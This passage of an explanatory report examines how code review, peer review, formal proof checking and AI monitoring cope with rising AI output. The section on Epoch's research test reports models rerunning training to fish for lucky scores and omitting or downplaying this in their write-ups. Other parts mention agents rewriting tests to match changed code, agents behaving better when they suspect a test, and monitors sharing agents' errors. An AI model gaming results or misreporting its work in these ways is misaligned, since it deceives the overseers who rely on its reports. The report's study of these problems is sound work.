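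If the work arriving for review grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before the overload. But Naito's figures are calculations rather than forecasts, and they assume a constant growth rate. AI adoption will presumably level off at some point, and the overload may never come if reviewers' productivity grows as fast as the work.

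### What studies of code review have found

In June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to a GitHub figure cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026).

The most alarming figures come from firms that sell tools for managing or reviewing code. Faros AI, an analytics firm, collected data on 22,000 developers and compared the periods when each organisation used AI least and most. Median time in review rose by 441.5 percent, and the number of pull requests merged (accepted into the program) without any review rose by 31.3 percent. Osmani adds that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 percent. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared 320 pull requests written with AI help with 150 that people wrote alone, and found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-assisted group. GitClear found that daily AI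 users wrote about four times as much code as non-users but were only about 12 percent more productive than they had been a year earlier.

Osmani warns that Faros and CodeRabbit have a commercial interest, but finds it reassuring that the datasets agree. The datasets' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of these firms benefit if customers worry about review. The Faros comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from other changes between the two periods.

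Vendor surveys suggest that many developers skip checks they consider worthwhile. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers in 2026 and found that 96 percent did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48 percent always verified it before committing it to the project.

Better evidence on reviewers comes from a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and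 kept rising with use, and the company came close to its target in the tenth month.

By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers reversed changes no more often than before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat.

By the available measures, quality held while human review became thinner. Perhaps the earlier reviews had caught few serious faults, the automated reviewers made up for the lost attention, or the faults had not surfaced yet. The share of AI-written changes rose fastest after November 2025, so many had been in use for less than six months when the study ended, and people reverse a change only after noticing that it is wrong. The firm was also a favourable case, with unlimited access to the tools and a strong commitment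 to using them.

Randomised trials are of limited help here because the main ones measured how quickly people wrote code. A paper by He and colleagues summarises trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI, and a field study in which experienced open-source developers using older AI tools were 19 percent slower. In another controlled experiment, developers who extended code that others had written with AI's help found it no harder to maintain. None of these results shows how well reviewers work when their queue has doubled.

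Academic studies of public projects disagree, partly because they count differently. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research that found no record of human review for 61.4 percent of AI agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked only merged pull requests over time. In mid-2025, more than half of those from agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the figure for human authors, about 14 percent. This is the best evidence that developers began to check AI's work more carefully as they got used to it.

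Their result depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it, compared with 21.5 percent of human pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as independent, and less if not. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time.

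Studies disagree even about how much discussion agents' pull requests attract. Agarwal and colleagues found that they attracted less than human ones, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports more comments on average for four of the five agents it covers. Both studies found that developers merged agents' changes faster. Much of this research relies on comments and approvals that GitHub records. Treude and Baltes point out that some developers now review code inside their conversation with the agent, which leaves no such record. The Faros figure for unreviewed changes could therefore keep rising even if people checked every change.

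### Projects that restrict outside changes

The strain on reviewers is easiest to see in open-source projects, where anyone may read the code and propose changes. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) reports that the AI project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. Ronacher compares adding capacity to buying a bigger bathtub, which delays the overflow but doesn't prevent it. Pi, another project he describes, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust.

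Treude and Baltes found the same response elsewhere when they reviewed 50 documents published between October 2025 and October 2026 about how to change pull requests. The terminal program Ghostty closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for, and only maintainers can change the code of the web browser Ladybird. The Rust language project accepts AI-generated changes only if contributors disclose them and arrange them in advance, and reviewers may close the rest "no questions asked". GitHub now lets projects cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders or turn pull requests off. Of the measures described in the documents, projects had put restrictions into practice most often.

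The maintainers raised the question of what contributors owe a project in all nine of their documents, and never named the volume of requests or the load on GitHub's systems as a problem. The reason Ghostty gave when it adopted its policy was that AI had removed the effort that used to limit careless contributions. Ma makes the same argument about papers.

Code from outside contributors is also less valuable to a project than it used to be. OpenAI does not accept outside changes to the code of its programming agent, Codex, because Codex makes them fairly easy to write. If code is easy to write, the useful part of a contribution is the idea. The founder of the payment project jPOS has suggested that outsiders submit instructions for an agent, which maintainers would refine and run themselves. Treude and Baltes found no project that worked this way.

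Restricting contributions protects today's reviewers but somewhat reduces the supply of future ones. Newcomers to open source have traditionally earned the right to approve changes by making good ones in public, which they cannot do in a closed project. This is the junior problem in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, except that here the maintainers cause it deliberately.

### Tests and staged release instead of reading

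Many engineers think reading every line was never the best use of a reviewer, and Osmani says the volume of code has already ended the practice. He would match human attention to the harm a change could do. A change to a minor setting would get an automatic check and a glance, while a change to a payment system would get tests, a security review and a person who knows the system well. He describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer working alone, who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand and relies on automatic checks afterwards. Osmani thinks this is reasonable for Chen but would be dangerous for a large team with an old system and many users.

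Tests may be able to replace some human review. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites 2008 research in which formal code inspections found 60 to 65 percent of hidden defects, while most kinds of testing found about 30 percent. If three kinds of test each miss 70 percent of defects, and miss them independently, together they miss about 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That is about as many as a formal inspection misses, and far more thorough checking than a quick approval of a pull request provides.

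The calculation fails if the tests share an error with the code. An AI agent often writes both. Osmani warns that it may change what a program does and then change the test to match, so he advises reviewers to read changes to the tests more carefully than changes to the code.

Engineers can also limit the damage by releasing a change to a few users first. If one user in a hundred gets the new version and a fault appears at once, the firm can withdraw it after about a hundredth of the harm of a full release. In Catalini, Hui and Wu's terms, staged release makes verification cheaper by shortening *t*, the wait for feedback.

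Some faults are hard to notice at first. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software in use, told LeadDev about a period when Anthropic accidentally served worse answers from its AI models. Error rates and response times looked normal, and the fault showed only in how many turns users needed and how satisfied they were. A slow leak of private data would be even harder to notice in a small trial.

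Fong-Jones has a commercial reason to favour monitoring, but her own firm, Honeycomb, hasn't found it sufficient. Its pull requests had roughly doubled in a year while its number of engineers grew by about 40 percent, an increase of around 43 percent per engineer. The firm's security rules require a person to review every change, and a large backlog had built up. "You cannot sit there and review code all day," she said, because tired reviewers start to approve everything. Some of her colleagues now direct the AI together in one room, so that several people understand the code as the AI writes it.

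Sorting changes by risk has limits too. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) analyses a filter that takes little effort to run and ranks many items so that people can look for important ones among the few at the top. At best, the number of extra finds grows with the square root of the number of items ranked. If the volume quadruples and people can examine no more than before, they find up to twice as many important items. But there are four times as many to find, so the share they catch falls by at least half. Without the filter, it would fall by three-quarters. Many filters will do worse. If scores follow a bell curve, the number of extra finds grows only logarithmically when people can examine just a small fraction of the items. The analysis also assumes that nobody tries to fool the filter.

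### Submissions, invented references and AI-written reviews

Scientists can rarely release a paper to one reader in a hundred and withdraw it if it fails, and they are producing more papers. Between January and August 2026, researchers sent 230,322 papers to arXiv, the main site for sharing papers in mathematics, physics and computer science before peer review. That was 26.8 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*. Entries in the mathematics section rose by 33.5 percent.

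The same study compared mathematics with a weighted mix of other arXiv fields that had closely followed it until the end of 2025. In 2026 mathematics rose 11.9 percent above the mix. The gap doesn't establish that AI caused the rise, but it may also understate AI's effect, because researchers in the comparison fields use AI too. The number of mathematics authors with at least ten papers in those eight months rose from 107 to 289.

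References are a convenient measure of carelessness, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. AI systems sometimes invent plausible references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases. They took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess, because some references always fail to match due to misprints or obscure sources. They estimate that papers posted in 2025 contained 146,932 invented references in the four collections they studied. By August 2025 the rate of invented references was 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a site for social science papers. Most of the affected papers had only a few, which suggests careless authors more than wholly fake papers.

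A study in the medical journal *The Lancet*, described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found far fewer. It checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and confirmed 4,046 as fabricated over about three years. Its count is probably too low, because it covered only references with a standard identifier, and an invented reference may well lack one. But both studies found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which confirmed each case by hand, also found a rise on a small scale, from three invented references in one computing education conference's 2025 papers to 17 in 2026.

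Existing checks missed most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of those sent to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing references. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3 percent of the invented references were still in the published versions. That second figure may overstate how much the journals missed, because a real but obscure source also fails to match, and a journal would rightly keep it. A referee could have caught an invented reference by looking it up, which is far easier than checking an argument.

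Some referees are having AI write their reviews. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), by Yan, Glickman and colleagues, describes an August 2026 discussion among journal editors. Paul Albert of *Statistics in Medicine* recalled receiving a report that AI had evidently written. It recommended acceptance, and he was unsure what to do with it. Another editor, Lan Wang, had to invite about five people to get two reviews.

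The editors disagreed about whether papers had become worse. Albert saw more incoherent submissions but couldn't tell whether AI was responsible. Minge Xie noticed that careful authors used AI to present their work better, which made weak papers harder to reject at first sight, so more of them went on to associate editors. Better writing can therefore add to reviewers' work, even when it makes each paper easier to read.

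### New rules for papers

arXiv has reacted much as the open-source projects did. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made such articles quick to write. Over the following months it made more authors find an established researcher to endorse them. Ghostty's vouching rule works the same way, and so did the Royal Society's old practice of hearing a paper only if a fellow vouched for it. Endorsement keeps out some junk, but it is also a barrier to independent scholars and to people at poorly connected institutions. Wang's colleague on the panel, Yulin Hswen of *JAMA*, feared a similar effect at journals, where overwhelmed editors may fall back on authors they already know.

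Most journals have relied on disclosure. The policies that Yan and colleagues compare generally hold human authors responsible for everything in a paper and ask them to report substantial use of AI. The publisher Wiley also forbids referees to upload a manuscript to an AI system or have one write the report, though they may use AI to polish their own thoughts. These rules are hard to enforce. Hswen said that *JAMA* records suspected AI use by reviewers but finds it hard to prove, and hard to punish when reviewers are scarce. *The Generative AI Gold Rush* cites a study of 5,114 journals, about 70 percent of which had an AI policy. AI-written text was spreading at similar rates in journals with and without one.

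In 2026 arXiv also limited each person to two submissions a month, a rule that moderators can enforce by counting. Someone who used the whole allowance could still post 16 papers in eight months, and more than 99 percent of the mathematics authors active between January and August 2026 had their names on fewer than ten. The limit may stop the most extreme cases and people who post several papers at once, but it would allow most of the growth in mathematics papers.

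## How far machines can do the checking

Projects that close pull requests to strangers, and archives that cap submissions, protect reviewers by giving them less to read. Machines could also do some of the checking, but how much depends mainly on whether they have something exact to compare the work with. The table starts with the work that machines can check most easily.

| Work | What a machine can compare it with | What people still have to judge |
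|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The rules of logic | Whether the formal statement means what was intended |
| Program rebuilt from a finished one | The original program | Whether the new code is readable, and whether anyone may publish it |
| Program with a formal specification | The specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| Research paper | The paper itself and general knowledge | What is missing, and which reported errors are real |
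| Open-ended research | Often only the researcher's own records | Whether the result is new and sound |
| Conduct of an AI agent | Its instructions and a log of its actions | Whether it would act the same way outside a test |

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. The steps of a formal proof go down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many that a computer generally has to check them, as the mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

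At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read Alpöge's code. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent program checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's own timeline for finding the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November. The proof therefore took weeks to find and minutes to check, whereas human reviewers of AI-written code often take longer than the AI took to write it.

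The day after the release, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes their checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof file. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported file. That file contains no executable code, so malicious instructions hidden in the original could not interfere with these checkers.

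People still had to read the statement itself, which is short: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Here ζ is the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The negative even numbers are known zeros, and the function has no finite value at 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded the statement to suit Alpöge's argument.

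Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool made by the company whose model had helped find the proof. This would be a weakness if his log were the only one, but many other people ran the checks too.

Checking the proof by computer doesn't give anyone an understanding of it. Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain it from end to end. A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude was more than 250,000 pages long, and he chose not to publish it.

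### What has the computer proved?

A proof can be valid and still prove something other than what its readers think. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a misstated theorem in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so the theorem is false if a programmer writes it for all natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the faulty statement, though nobody could then prove it. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are worse, because Lean accepts the proof and nothing looks wrong.

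In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard finds that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" can't tell what the computer has checked. The code is still useful, since a sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers that had none.

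People have more to check when a statement needs more new definitions. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, because experts had already vetted the library definitions behind it. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. That is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against a mistake that put an extra group on the list, because the theorem would still be true and the proof would still work.

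### Bugs in the checkers

Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits found a bug that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and used it to get a tiny false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem past the checker (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The real formal proof takes 13 million lines. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, but Sutherland compiled Alpöge's proof with version 4.33.1, so a pass from that version alone would have left some doubt.

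Lean's users deal with this by having several independently written programs check the same exported proof, hoping that a bug in one is absent from the others. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that this worked well for years. Then in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people quickly found a number of bugs in Lean and other proof systems. Some also worried that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

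The 36 checkers now in a public collection all apply Lean's rules of logic, so a flaw in those rules could make them all accept a false theorem, much as a misprint appears in every copy of a printed edition. Breitner first tried to build a checker that justified each of its steps in a simpler logical system, but it was too slow. His later program, con-leche, which took just over three minutes on the Riemann hypothesis, comes with a general proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem.

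### Rebuilt games and a proved compression program

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games also have an exact standard. They try to write source code that compiles to the program players bought, and a computer can compare the result with the original. This makes the work well suited to AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). An agent can try a version, see where it differs and try again thousands of times without asking anyone. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI for work that had taken volunteer teams years. That month the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026).

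The comparison tests only whether the rebuilt game matches the original, so any bug in the original will also be in the rebuilt one. An exact match doesn't show that the new code is easy for people to read, or that its author has the right to publish it.

Some programs can be checked against a mathematical standard instead of an original. In *Lean* (2026), Lean's chief architect, de Moura, described how a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved that compressing any file smaller than about a gigabyte and decompressing it again returns the same file. No set of tests could try every such file. But a program that stored files without shrinking them would also satisfy this theorem. People had to know that they wanted small files as well as intact ones, and most software has far more requirements.

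### A hundred planted errors

A research paper rarely has a specification or an original to check it against, so an AI reviewer has to rely on the text and on what it learned in training. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured how many planted errors such reviewers find. He listed 62 types of error, from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims, and put ten errors into each of ten published psychology papers. The AI models found nearly all of the first set, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting text. In one paper he removed a statistical step that the analysis required, and in another he cut the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated.

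Litvak reports scores for eleven set-ups. Nine were versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, some of them the same model with different settings, and two were commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A separate AI model judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked its decisions.

| System | Planted errors found, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per planted error found | Cost per paper |
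|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 | by subscription |

The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the general-purpose models found 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. A University of Chicago group got a similar result when it used the same method on papers from eight subject areas. Its best configuration found 71.6 percent of the errors.

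All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements that its authors had registered their plan in advance and reported every measure they took. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful referee would probably have asked about this. Litvak points to an earlier benchmark in which AI models did badly at spotting deleted passages even when given both the original and the shortened document.

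Litvak did not measure false alarms. The ten papers must have had faults before he altered them, so some of the systems' other comments were probably right. Others were probably wrong, since he notes that these models are known to report errors that don't exist. If a person needed five minutes to judge each comment, the best system's 51 comments per paper would take more than four hours. The eleven set-ups together produced about 360 comments per paper, which would take 30 hours, though software could merge the duplicates.

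The test also can't show what share of the errors in ordinary papers an AI would find, because nobody knows how common each type of error is. If omissions are more common in real papers than in his sample, that share could be much lower. He ran these models between March and June 2026, and newer ones may do better. Some economics journals are already adding Refine.ink's assessments to their submission process.

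Reviewing code should be easier, because a reviewer can often prove that a bug is real by running the program on an input that triggers it. This makes false alarms easy to dismiss. But if a program lacks a safeguard that nobody specified, the reviewer may have the same trouble that Litvak's systems had with missing sentences.

### What a second checker adds

Pooling the systems raised the total from 71 to 93 because they missed different errors. When checkers miss errors independently, as with independent software tests, their miss rates multiply, so *n* checkers that each miss a fraction *m* of the errors together miss *m*ⁿ. If each checker misses 29 in 100 errors, as the best system did, two together miss about 8 and three miss about 2.

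The gain is smaller if some errors are hidden from every checker. Let *s* be the fraction of errors hidden from all of them, and let each checker miss a fraction *q* of the rest. Then *n* checkers together miss *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ. The middle column of the table uses Litvak's seven hidden errors and sets *q* at about 0.24, so that one checker still misses 29.

| Number of checkers | Errors left if they miss independently | Errors left if 7 are hidden from all | Errors left if all miss the same ones |
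|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 29 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 29 |
| 4 | under 1 | 7 | 29 |

Litvak's results look most like the middle column, since the total number of errors found levelled off quickly as he added systems. At the rates he reports, eleven fully independent checkers would have missed about one error in 6,500, whereas his systems together missed seven in 100. Running the same model several times turned up no further errors, as in the last column, so asking a model again is like comparing two copies of one printed edition.

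Pooling could become less useful as people rely on it. If authors run their drafts through the leading models before submitting them, they will fix whatever those models find. A journal that then uses the same models will get few comments, and most of the remaining errors will be ones those models miss. Models from different companies may also grow more alike as they are trained on each other's output. A human referee who has run similar experiments can notice a missing detail that every model misses, so even a few hours of that referee's time could help more than adding another model.

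*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of AI systems that do research, similarly warns against trusting its own AI reviewer in isolation.

Ma doubts that better models alone will solve the problem. One improved generator can produce many more papers, but an improved checker still has to work through each of them. Authors know which evidence supports which claim, but much of that structure is lost when they write it up as prose, and every reviewer has to reconstruct it. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. A claim with no support would stand out, which might expose some of the omissions that AI reviewers miss. The blueprint is still a prototype, and an AI could fill one in as plausibly as it writes a paper.

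### Research without a known answer

Checking is harder still when an AI system does the research and reports its own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain once the researchers allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

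Both models' write-ups made their results look better than they were. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, and Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training to get a lucky one. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which looks like progress. Records of their reasoning show that both recognised that rerunning would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were. Epoch's researchers had to check each result themselves, which they think undercuts the value of using AI for research.

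A team led by Sayash Kapoor at Princeton University gave an AI system the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The judges were better informed this time, because they had written the original papers. They gave one of the AI's papers two points out of six and the other one point, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article from *Nature*'s publisher. The system ran hundreds of experiments, caught some of its own fabrications and did not cheat, a better record than in Epoch's test. But it settled on its hypotheses too early and reviewed its own work too leniently.

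Both tests depended on people who had already answered the question. A new question has no human result to compare with and no author who has spent months on it. Even routine office work takes effort to grade. Epoch also tested AI on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65 percent on average, and that this testing took more work than running most standard benchmarks, which often include only tasks that are easy to grade. Benchmark scores can therefore overstate how much of the work machines can check, as well as how much they can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports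 that the abilities AI needs for research are getting harder to measure.

### Testing and watching AI agents

An AI agent's conduct is the hardest thing to check, because a developer needs to know what the agent will do in situations nobody has tried. Developers usually put the agent in invented situations and watch what it does. But an agent that recognises a situation as invented may behave better than it would elsewhere. Setting aside the trials in which the agent mentions a test doesn't solve this, because the agent may suspect a test without mentioning it.

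The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. Agents have failed to do so in recent incidents, one of them during the institute's own testing.

Developers therefore also watch agents while people are using them. They often use another AI model as a monitor, which reads the agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning so that it can block harmful steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A monitor may also share the agent's errors, especially if both run on the same model, and approve an action for the same bad reason that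 led the agent to choose it.

Even a good monitor leaves work for people. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would set off about 11 alerts, ten of them false. A company with 1,000 such agents would get nearly 11,000 alerts a day. If each alert took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 110 people reviewing them full-time, and the monitor would still miss about 100 harmful actions a day.

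## Which checking institutions to build in advance

Some checks take an afternoon to add, but a company that needs more than 110 people to review its monitor's alerts can't find them in the week the alerts start. Governments and companies with limited money have to decide which kinds of checking to start building now.

### A test for early building

An institution is worth building before people urgently need it if it takes years to build, can't be added afterwards, and would do serious harm by its absence. Printers could add an errata list to a finished book within days, so they lost little by waiting until faults turned up. But a printer who hadn't recorded who bought his books could not reconstruct the list later, so he had no way to reach those buyers when somebody found a new fault.

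Suppose an institution takes five years to build at $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. There is a 20 percent chance that people will need it when it is ready, and not having it would then cost them $500 million. The expected loss from not building it is $100 million, twice the building cost, so it is worth starting now. But if an institution designed today has only a 40 percent chance of checking the right things, the expected benefit falls to $40 million, which is less than the building cost. Much of the disagreement about building early is about how likely an early design is to check the right things.

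The table applies the first two conditions to eight candidates. Going without any of them could be expensive.

| Institution | What it checks | Who would mostly pay | Nearest counterpart in print | Takes years to build? | Can people add it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewers | Single pieces of work | Employers and governments | Correctors and specialist editors | Yes | Only after years of training |
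| External auditors | A company's systems and its claims about them | Donors, governments or the companies | Physicians who inspected apothecaries' shops | Yes | Yes, but old evidence may be gone |
| Incident reporting | What has gone wrong in use | Companies and regulators | Errata lists | The office doesn't, but a useful record does | Not for incidents nobody recorded |
| Proof of origin | Who or what made a contribution | Publishers and software hosts | The Stationers' register | Probably a few | Not for work already in circulation |
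| Machine-checkable specifications | Whether a program or proof meets an exact statement | Authors and volunteers | Sea tables calculated twice | Shared definitions do | Usually |
| Reference standards | Whether different checkers' results are comparable | Governments and professional bodies | Official drug handbooks | Yes | Yes, but old results may not fit |
| Recall and repair | Whether a known fault is still in use | Developers | Replacement leaves | No | Not for downloaded copies |
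| Legal liability | Who caused a harm and must pay for it | Whoever caused it, and insurers | The £300 fine for the "Wicked Bible" | Yes, through laws and courts | Seldom for past harm |

### Reviewers take years to train

People learn to review by doing junior work, which AI systems now do. Catalini and colleagues add that experts worsen the shortage of reviewers when they write down what they know so that a company can train an AI system on it, because this reduces the demand for people like them.

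The amount of work to review can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. According to Naito, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. A patent office cannot train enough examiners in a month to handle such an increase.

Steady hiring helps less than it seems to. If an office can review twice as much work as it receives, and the work grows by 30 percent a year, the office falls behind after *t* years, where

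1.3ᵗ = 2(1 + *at*)

and *a* is the share of its original staff that it adds each year. With no hiring, *t* is 2.6 years. Adding a tenth of the original staff every year raises it to 3.9 years, and adding a fifth raises it to about five and a half. These figures assume that recruits are useful at once. If they need five years of training, none of them is ready when the office falls behind.

Naito's alternative is to limit how much work reaches the reviewers. An office would score each submission by things a computer can count, such as claims, pages and references, and would admit only as much as its staff could examine. The rest would wait, and the wait would be tied to the submitter's identity so that nobody could avoid it by submitting again. In Naito's simulations, which rest on assumed growth rates, the limit gains a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most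 runs, though, the advantage disappears if the limit's effect on the load fades within about six years. Honest applicants would also have to wait, which Naito counts as a drawback. The limit is useful mainly to an office that trains reviewers during the years it gains.

An employer who trains a junior reviewer may lose that reviewer to a competitor, which is a reason for governments to pay part of the cost of training. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good. So far, lawmakers have mostly required review without providing reviewers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Naito points out that such rules depend on reviewers having enough time to do the work.

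### Auditors and what companies let them see

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company is to have. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

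The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed on dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are in place, and they have no deadline for finishing.

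The accord doesn't define a qualified or independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could be audited by the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she gains from stricter rules, but the omission still matters. An auditor who examines only what the company chooses can miss the worst problems, just as a corrector who sees only the cleanest pages misses the ones with the most errors.

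The best example so far of an audit with real access is the non-profit METR's work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

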